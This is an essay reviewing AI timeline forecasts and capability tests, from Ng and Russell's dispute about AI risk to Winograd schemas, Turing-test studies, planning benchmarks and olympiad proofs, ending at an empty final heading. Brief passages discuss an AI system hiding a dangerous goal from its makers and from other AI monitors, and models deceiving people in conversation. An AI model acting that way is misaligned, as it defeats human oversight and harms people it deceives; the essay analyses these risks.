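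The early part of the forecast matters more than the median for deciding when to start preparing. The 2023 respondents collectively gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, four years after the survey.

In a preprint of the same study, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also reported that researchers expected AI to take another 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem. AI solved one in September 2026. In 2025, a quarter of the experts in another survey gave AI only a 30% chance of doing this by 2040, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Researchers have also forecast dates that were too early. Respondents to later surveys gave later dates for 15 of 18 tasks that researchers had forecast in 2016.

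Forecasters outside the profession moved further. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) records that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. (Some of the "AI 2027" forecasters pushed their own dates back during 2025, and two of them brought theirs forward again in 2026, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes.)

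The most recent large panel gave later dates for a carefully defined milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked them to imagine a commercially available AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The milestone is reached in the year when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

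The median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80%. If it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that condition, a person who held both of the experts' median answers would give only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The same person would give a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, because the experts gave a 25% chance by that year if it happens before 2100.

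These dates do not show that experts have become more doubtful since 2023, because the panel and the milestone were different. The dates may also be too late. The panel's median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. METR reported three hours and six minutes for an Anthropic model on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

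### Russell's asteroid

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accepted for the sake of argument that superhuman AI might be far off. But in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (October 2019), he argued that the right time to worry also depends on how long a solution takes. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how much time it needed.

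Safety work has to start no later than the date advanced AI arrives minus the time the work takes. Ng was right to do something else if AI is 300 years away and safety takes 20 years to work out, but if AI is 40 years away and safety takes 50, the work is already late. Once the survey estimates are in decades rather than centuries, the argument depends on how long preparation takes, and Ng had given no estimate of that.

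Russell also called the analogy false. It relies on the idea that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat once they arrived.

Russell's case never required AI to be close. In 2016 he wrote that there were probably decades to plan. The same year, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply he wrote with a colleague, defended the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the same ground against Oren Etzioni, who also endorsed Ng's analogy.

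The asteroid analogy does make early work look easier than it was. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and predict the effects of its impact, but in 2015 nobody knew what kind of AI might turn out to be dangerous, and early safety work might have been aimed at the wrong kind. This objection is the part of Ng's position that held up best. Russell did propose that people stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, but nobody could be sure that this would suit later systems. The objection has weakened since, because researchers can now study misbehavior in those systems directly.

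Ng does not appear to have answered Russell.

### What Ng has said since 2023

Ng's estimate of the distance has shrunk. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, an April 2023 conversation about a proposed pause in AI development, he still described AGI and "evil sentient killer robots" as further-out, speculative worries. *Andrew Ng opportunities in AI 2023*, a summary by adamzhang1987 of a talk that July, reports that he predicted AGI in decades, though a listener's notes are weak evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’* reports that he called AGI a distant possibility in late 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* provides better evidence for the "decades" estimate, which he repeated in a February 2026 interview. AGI and "AI turning evil" are different milestones, so the two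 estimates do not strictly conflict, but distance from human-level AI was a large part of his reason for calm in 2015.

By 2023 his main argument had changed. That June, after prominent scientists signed a statement on the risk of extinction, Ng wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any such risk. He respected some of the signatories, so he promised to consult people who were worried and report back. After consulting them, he wrote that October in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm* that their arguments were "frustratingly vague" and amounted to "it could happen".

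In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Ng estimated a less than one in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity within a century. He then gave a less than one in 100 chance to each of two further events: that other leading systems would fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and that it would gain the means to kill everyone. Multiplied together, these upper limits come to one in 10 million.

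None of the three numbers relies on advanced AI being far away. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, but they deserve more scrutiny than he gave them. Multiplying the numbers works only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. A system able to hide a dangerous goal from its makers would probably be good at hiding it from other AI systems too, and those systems might have the same fault if companies had trained them in similar ways. Carlsmith's limit also applies here, so anyone who takes the total literally can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it to 0.1%.

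In his Senate statement, Ng also departed from the Mars analogy by calling for work on the problem, which he had thought unproductive in 2015. He asked Congress to fund government agencies to develop realistic risk scenarios, including catastrophic ones, and to estimate the probability of each. He expected this work to filter out unrealistic worries.

In the same statement, Ng also came closest to stating a condition for concern. He suggested that an "early warning" of AI-enabled bioweapons would come when pharmaceutical companies could create numerous cures quickly and cheaply, since well-funded companies would probably master the technology before terrorists did. Outsiders could observe this sign, although Ng set no number or price. It might also come too late, because a weapon doesn't need the years of trials that a new drug must go through before anyone can call it a cure.

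In January 2026 Ng finally proposed a specific test, but it was a test for AGI. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call center operator and then taking calls. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge doesn't reveal the tasks in advance, developers can't tune a model to them. Ng argued that companies had been claiming to be close to AGI by lowering the standard for it. If a machine passed, he would have to accept that it was AGI by this measure, but he did not say he would then worry about extinction.

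In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was stoking them to win publicity and shape regulation. The latest wave had begun when a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to have been a company's attempt at publicity. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, says her outlet's reporting found that the posts that followed were imitative, not coordinated. In any case, a motive for spreading a warning does not make it false, and Ng himself had acknowledged in 2023 that many of the worried people were sincere.

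The Mars comparison does not appear in Ng's 2023 letters, his Senate statement or his proposal for an AGI test, though he does not seem to have withdrawn it. He had never set a criterion that AI could meet, so this is not quite moving the goalposts. He had also argued from the start that there was "no realistic path", but in 2015 he meant no path from the software of the day. In 2023 he told the Senate that he saw no plausible path from AI at all. He now needs this much stronger claim, because Russell's objection applies if advanced AI is decades away, as Ng estimates.

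## Tests of language understanding and common sense

Ng never named an AI achievement that would worry him. Language researchers were more specific about what machines couldn't do, and they wrote short questions to show it. Any adult can answer these questions from everyday knowledge, and many researchers expected a machine would need the same knowledge. Language models now answer almost all of them, so the dispute is now about what a right answer shows.

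### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wanted a replacement because crude chatbots had fooled judges with small talk. The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Levesque's best-known question asks what is too large in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "large" is replaced with "small".

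A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, where the change alters what a pronoun refers to. Grammar doesn't help identify the referent, because both sentences have the same structure. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz give an example about a customer who walks into a bank and stabs a teller. If "he" then goes to the emergency room, "he" is the teller, but if "he" goes to the police station, "he" is the customer. Getting both right seems to require some knowledge of injuries, hospitals, crimes and arrests.

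Levesque tried to exclude schemas that could be solved by shortcuts. A schema is invalid if the meanings of single words reveal what the pronoun refers to, as in a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant. It is also invalid if word associations give away the answer, as when a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

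The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and offers two possible answers, so a program that guesses will average 50%. A program that follows any rule that ignores the changed word will also average 50%. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other. The designers therefore took a score well above 50% as a sign of some understanding, and a score near 100% as the human level.

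To win a prize, a system had to score at least 90% and come within three percentage points of the rate at which people agreed on the answers. Morgenstern and colleagues thought that a system with enough common sense to do this should also be useful for planning, diagnosis and understanding stories.

### From guessing to 90%

The Winograd Schema Challenge was held as a competition only once, in 2016. The best of six systems scored 58% on a preliminary round of pronoun questions, and none advanced to the round of Winograd schemas. Researchers continued to test their systems on a standard set of 273 published sentences. The scores in the table come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

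| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A rule-based program that looked up relevant knowledge | 57.1% |
| 2018 | A language model built for the task | 63.7% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, with no special training on pronouns | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, with extra training on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Facebook's RoBERTa, trained on a much larger set of similar questions | 90.1% |

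People scored 92.1% on about half of these sentences in one study. (Another study reported 86.5% for the full set, without describing its method.) GPT-2 thus closed about a quarter of the gap between the best earlier language model and people, and nine months later the gap had almost disappeared.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built the larger set of questions, WinoGrande, because systems were approaching human scores without any obvious common sense. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 questions. They trained many simple classifiers on random samples and threw out questions that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right, since those probably contained a statistical giveaway. About 12,000 questions remained. People score 94% on WinoGrande, and by 2021 a system called UNICORN had scored 91.2%.

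WinoGrande was harder than the original in one respect but weaker in another. Its filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, and Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining questions had no partner. Without the partner, a shortcut could score above 50%. Some questions also contained their own answer, such as one asking whether the tables or the square tablecloths were square.

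### What the challenge's authors concluded

Davis wrote most of the original schemas, and he and Leora Morgenstern helped turn them into a competition. Both are co-authors of *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, as is Gary Marcus. They conclude that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

The designers say they confused the task with one method of doing it. People seem to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to as well. Language models instead learned enough patterns from huge amounts of text to choose correctly, while still giving nonsensical answers to other simple questions. Models that picked the right noun often could not pick the right explanation for that choice. The schemas also covered only part of common sense, with almost nothing on how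 people reason about what others believe.

The authors changed the criterion after machines had met it, but they admit that the old one was wrong and explain why. Other researchers had predicted the problem. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. A year later another researcher asked the designers whether this test alone would convince them of a system's intelligence. A third thought that a smart graduate student could probably solve it. The paper's lead author, Vid Kocijan, was the graduate student behind the 72.5% score. Dismissing the 90% result was consistent with Hofstadter's original position, but it required the designers to concede that he had been right.

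They were less careful in proposing a replacement test. They suggested larger tasks that models now do every day, such as answering open-ended questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions, but they set no pass mark. They also wrote that solving the trophy question was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reliable common sense. That was logically reasonable, but the same method, scaled up, later produced models that program and prove theorems. The 2019 scores were poor evidence that those systems had common sense, but better evidence of how far the method would go.

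### The least impressive thing AI could not do

Winograd schemas also came up in the best-known attempt to make skeptical experts commit to predictions, which Yudkowsky (2017) describes in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argues against waiting for a sign that AGI is near. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, he says, but it lets people leave without looking foolish. In an experiment he cites, 75% of students who were alone in a room filling with smoke responded to it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. He expects no event to make it similarly safe, socially, to react to AGI.

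Yudkowsky describes an early 2017 conference panel of eminent researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other said that AI would not score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where a recent result had been between 50% and 60%.

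The second prediction was right. A 2017 system scored 70%, but on a modified set of schemas, and GPT-2 had only just passed 70% on the standard set when the two years ended in early 2019. No robot is known to have emptied dishwashers reliably by then either. But scores reached 90% before the end of 2019, less than a year after the deadline.

Forecasters outside the field were also unsure. Metaculus' *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (2016) asked whether there would be significant progress by 2018, and the community gave it a 33% chance. The site resolved the question as ambiguous, perhaps because nobody held another competition.

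Neither panelist had said that success would alarm them. Yudkowsky had asked what AI could not do, and they told him.

### Three sets of trick questions

Once models could handle pronouns, skeptics published other questions that they still got wrong.

Marcus and Davis published their tests in *MIT Technology Review* in August 2020, two months after OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3. In one, somebody pours a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but they have a cold and can't smell it, and they are very thirsty. GPT-3 continued the story by having them drink it, and then added, "You are now dead." Kocijan and colleagues mention that it also failed on an example from a 1972 thesis. Models of GPT-4's generation, from 2023, correctly treat the mixture of juices as harmless. In 2022, Alexander had already pointed out that newer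 models got several of Marcus's old examples right, and Marcus replied that a developer can fix particular examples while the same kinds of error turn up elsewhere. That is a fair point about any short list, but it leaves open how many kinds of error would have to disappear before he gave up the claim that the method is at fault.

Hofstadter and David Bender asked GPT-3 questions with absurd premises, and Hofstadter described the results in *The Economist* in June 2022. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was clueless about how clueless it was. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski soon showed that GPT-3 could reject many nonsensical questions if it was told in the instructions that some might be nonsense. The original test had therefore partly measured how GPT-3 interpreted its task,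 as well as what it knew. Early versions of ChatGPT still sometimes invented a Channel record, while GPT-4 usually pointed out that nobody can walk across. By the middle of 2023, Hofstadter had stopped defending the test and had become frightened of AI.

Yann LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained only on text, even "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Anyone can see this happen, he argued, but no text in the world explains it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could say what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 did so easily in 2023. LeCun does not appear to have withdrawn the example. In another interview with Fridman in 2024, he still argued that text carries far too little information about the physical world for a machine to reach human-level intelligence from text alone.

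The theory might still be right, since a model can describe a pushed table correctly and be unable to control a robot arm that pushes one. But LeCun chose the table because it seemed the clearest case, and he said "never". If a theory's prediction about its clearest case fails within a year, its less testable predictions deserve less trust too.

All three sets are biased in their authors' favor. People chose the questions at least partly because they expected a model to fail, so the sets can't be used to estimate how often it fails on ordinary questions. A later model's success on them is also weak evidence of how often it makes other mistakes.

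### Had the models seen the answers?

Researchers put the Winograd schemas online in 2011, and the trick questions appeared in widely read publications, so later models were probably trained on many of them. This is a particular problem for LeCun's example, because there may have been no text explaining what happens to an object on a pushed table before he spoke, but there was plenty afterwards, including the transcript.

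New questions did expose one early kind of cheating. Most entrants in the 2016 competition had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones. A 2015 system that scored 69% on a selected group of schemas also scored at chance on a different group.

For language models the evidence is more mixed. Kocijan and colleagues report that Yanai Elazar and others attributed much of the apparent progress to lenient scoring, remaining giveaways in the questions, and knowledge that had leaked from the training data. Scores fell significantly when they corrected for these. Another group found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner needs to get "it" repaired, which can be solved by associating "repaired" with "roof".

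Another test used schemas that Davis and his colleagues had never released, so systems could not have memorized them. In June 2019 a system scored 89.0% on it, against 96.1% for people. But that system had been trained on similar questions, so it may have relied on tricks that work only on pronouns. Elazar's analysis is also limited, because it covered systems trained this way and did not examine later models that needed no such training.

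Anyone can write new versions of the trick questions by replacing the juice with milk or the table with a tray. Current models rarely fail these versions, as they would if they had only memorized the published wording. Leaked questions may well have exaggerated the improvement from one model to the next, but they can't account for most of it.

### The Turing test

The Turing test avoids the problem of leaked questions, because the judge can ask anything and follow up on a weak answer. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen 2026, results first released in 2025) reports 1,023 games with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges who can't tell the two apart should pick the AI system about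 half the time.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 won 56% with the same instructions. When the two models were given some background and told only to convince the judge that they were human, they won 36% and 38% respectively. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21%, slightly less than the 23% won by ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Some judges who picked ELIZA said it was too rude to be an AI, but its low score shows that the judges were not just guessing.

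Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with fifteen-minute games. GPT-5 won 59% of them and LLaMa 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. LLaMa had won 65% against online judges in the shorter games, so the extra time may have helped the judges, but they still did no better than chance against GPT-5 and LLaMa.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found that GPT-4-Turbo failed when they set no time limit and followed Alan Turing's 1950 description as closely as they could. In that version, the machine has to fool judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Judges identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 of 37 games, but they identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37. The researchers suggest that models passed earlier tests because the time limits were short.

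Their own data offer little support for this explanation, because game length did not predict whether the judge was right. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed, and the researchers told it to write formally, in at most two sentences, while frequently making grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's results show how much such instructions matter.

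A newer experiment, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), partly tested both explanations. The researchers ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026, with no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for playing a human, so its strategy couldn't be credited to the researchers. They had predicted that it would fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

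Thirty-six games are too few to show that judges were only guessing, and the result is also consistent with judges being right about two thirds of the time. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one clue. Even so, the result is far from 36 out of 37. In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right in only 2.

It is less clear what passing the Turing test shows. Only 12% of the games in Jones and Bergen's study included questions about knowledge or reasoning, which Turing had expected judges to ask, while 61% included small talk. Ignorance was one of the better signs that a player was human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", since everyone now knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people.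 Philosophers had objected for decades that a machine might pass by imitation alone, so skeptics who shared that objection before 2025 are not moving the goalposts when they discount the result, even if it looks that way.

### Which of these were conditions for concern?

A Winograd-style question once served as a condition for concern. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked Amazon's Alexa about a trophy that wouldn't fit in his carry-on, and wrote in 2020 that a machine unable to understand the word "it" was hardly poised to take over the world. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces the article, in which he also rejects the Turing test as an early warning because, he argues, a machine that could pass it would already have reached human level. Few researchers now think that passing the test shows a machine has reached human level.

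The other tests concerned capability or understanding. Levesque wanted to measure common sense, and the 2017 panelists were asked what AI could do. Marcus and Davis were warning readers not to trust GPT-3. That is a concern about unreliable AI, and a better score would not have committed them to fearing a takeover. LeCun's example matters more to the argument about risk, because his doubts about language models are part of why he is not worried. The example turned out to be wrong, which weakens that reason, but he had never said that a model able to answer the question would worry him.

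Whatever the Turing test shows about intelligence, it is directly relevant to the danger of AI deceiving people. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that passing it could serve as a "red flag" that a chatbot is able to take advantage of people. GPT-4-Turbo did not pass their test, but GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's. Anyone who was waiting for evidence that AI could deceive strangers in conversation, and so commit fraud on a large scale, has had it since 2025.

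## Tests of reasoning and mathematics

Starting in 2022, several groups of researchers tested whether language models could solve problems that take many steps. Most concluded that the models couldn't, or that they did so only by imitating solutions in their training data. These tests have an advantage over trick questions because researchers can generate new problems, make them as long as they want, and have a program check every step of the answer.

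### Kambhampati's planning tests

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, worked on planning long before deep learning. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* he called language models "n-gram models on steroids", referring to simple programs that predict a word from the few before it. He saw nothing in how people train or use language models to suggest that they could do principled reasoning.

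His group built a set of tests, *PlanBench* (2022), and offered it as a "useful marker of progress" in planning and reasoning. Its best-known task, Blocksworld, is to find a series of moves that turns one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld uses the same problems but replaces the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. The new names make no difference to a program that follows the rules, but they should lower the score of one that relies on what people have written about stacking blocks.

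GPT-4 solved about 34% of the ordinary problems, according to the group's *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported results for newer models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6%, and none reached 5% on the disguised "Mystery" version. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, released a week before the paper, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When the researchers disguised the problems with new random strings, which the model could not have seen in training, it still solved 37.3%.

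Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an approximate reasoner, an advance on earlier models, which they had called approximate retrievers because they find and adapt text similar to what they have seen. But o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. When given problems with no solution, it recognized this 27% of the time and produced a complete, impossible plan 54% of the time. It also cost $42 per hundred problems, against 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, an ordinary planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each and guaranteed its answers. Valmeekam and colleagues argued that future tests of reasoning models should take account of efficiency, cost and guarantees.

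The larger problems were a fair extension of the test, since a system that has learned a method for stacking five blocks should be able to stack ten. The researchers acknowledged that the demand about cost was new, and explained that cost had mattered less when models did not vary the amount of computation with the problem. But a high price is only a reason to choose a different planner, and doesn't show that a model can't plan.

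Newer models then did well on both the disguised and the larger problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, although GPT-5.4 did much worse. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test of 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and allowed the models no tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner, limited to 30 minutes per task, solved 234.

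When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognized a familiar puzzle despite the random names, so memory may have helped. But in the four domains that it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than it had with the original names. The classical planners remain far cheaper to run and were clearly better in some domains, and a language model still can't guarantee that its plan is valid.

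Kambhampati's claim about retrieval is consistent with these results, because he had already put reasoning models in a separate category in 2024. His broader doubt about language models has held up less well, since reasoning models are language models with further training. He has since turned to the text that these models write before they answer. His group's position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), warns that calling this text "thinking" may give a false sense of what a model can do and whether it is correct. Weiyan Shi and colleagues provided some support for this when they found that deleting half of the text models had written before answering mathematics questions barely reduced performance. Kambhampati was still speaking on the subject in July 2026, in an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning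 Models*. This criticism concerns how a model reaches its answer, so it would apply even if every plan were correct.

### Oliver's kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple used school arithmetic to make a broader claim about reasoning. GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the leading models scored about 95% on it, but the questions had been public since 2021 and might have been in their training data. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses that changed the calculation, and versions with a clause that looked relevant but wasn't.

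In one altered problem, a boy called Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, though five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly undersized. The task is to find his total. The undersized kiwis still count, so Sunday's total is 2 × 44 = 88 and the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five undersized kiwis from Sunday's total, leaving 83, and answered 185.

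The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple suggested that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The results with new names and numbers give this only weak support. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell by a tenth of a point. Researchers led by Desi Ivanova argued that several of the reported differences were not statistically significant. In a later version of the paper, the Apple researchers conceded that this follows from Ivanova's assumptions,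 but they rejected those assumptions because they believe someone who truly understands a question should get it right every time, whatever the names in it.

The drops caused by the irrelevant clause are too large to dismiss as chance, and they revealed a real weakness. In another example, o1-preview took 10% off a shopping bill because the question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Giving the models eight worked examples of the same question without the distracting clause generally didn't fix the problem.

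It is less clear that this shows an absence of reasoning. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a pupil who has done hundreds of them might also assume that the five small kiwis matter, though the study did not test any pupils. The results also suggest that the weakness was a matter of degree, since o1-preview lost far less accuracy than the small models did, and relevant extra steps hardly affected it.

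### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 an overlapping team at Apple moved from arithmetic to puzzles. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *N* disks takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

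The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed on larger ones, starting at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less before answering, although they were well below their length limit. Including the solution method in the instructions made no real difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk tower, yet it failed after about four moves in a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. The researchers suggested that current methods might be encountering "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

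Alex Lawsen replied within days, in a paper that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three main objections:

- *Impossible puzzles.* With six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, the river-crossing puzzle has no solution, but Apple's program marked every model wrong for not solving it.
- *Long answers.* Models have a limit on how much they can write, and some stopped listing moves on purpose, explaining that they wanted to avoid making the answer too long.
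- *The form of the answer.* When Lawsen asked for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy. He acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

The first objection was right, and Apple's researchers removed those puzzles from a revised version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. But the limit on length can't explain a collapse at eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per move, the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. In his corrected reply, Lawsen admits that the collapse came well before the limit and attributes it to models deciding to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answered that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A decision to stop early would not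 explain an illegal move.

On the third objection, they replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so reproducing one is weak evidence of reasoning. They compared a model that does this to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The reply is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, which is a common exercise for beginning programmers.

Part of the collapse may also come from small errors adding up over a long task. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete a 31-move tower without a mistake about 73% of the time, a 255-move tower about 8% of the time, and a 1,023-move tower almost never. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model chooses each move as accurately as before. Lawsen mentions this argument only to criticize it, because other researchers had used it to claim a fundamental limit on language models,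 and it assumes that models can't recognize their own limitations and adapt. The collapse remained when Apple's team removed the randomness from how a model picks its words, but a model can make errors at a steady rate without it. Small errors can't be the whole explanation, because they don't account for the failure on the 11-move river crossing.

The barrier has since moved a long way. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote one valid plan of 1,729 steps. One of Apple's four puzzles was Blocksworld, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks, many of them far larger than Apple's. Gary Marcus nevertheless wrote, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, that a robotics study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper. In that study, a hybrid of a neural network and a rule-based planner succeeded in 78% of trials on an unfamiliar four-block task, while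 two purely neural robot controllers failed. The controllers weren't reasoning models, so the result supports his long-standing preference for hybrids more than it supports Apple's conclusion.

### Olympiad proofs

A program can mark the answers to puzzles and arithmetic problems, but a mathematical proof is harder to mark because a model can reach the right conclusion by a faulty argument, or write something that only sounds like an argument. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports what it calls the first evaluation of proofs that models wrote in ordinary language. In spring 2025, its researchers gave 11 leading reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the points, and most of the others earned less than 5%. The study found "substantial limitations" in current models' ability to write rigorous proofs.

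Four months later, at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Many forecasters had expected this to take longer. These systems also wrote their proofs in ordinary language. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites DeepMind's announcement and a paper reporting that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model of the spring, could also win gold. If so, its spring score partly reflected how people had used it.

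*Proof or Bluff?* assessed "current" models, so the July result didn't contradict its finding, but it did show how quickly such a finding can go out of date. Observers also asked how specialized the new systems were. One participant in the forum discussion *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* thought that OpenAI's system might have succeeded without much training for contests, whereas DeepMind had engineered its system for the task to some extent.

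### Research mathematics in 2026

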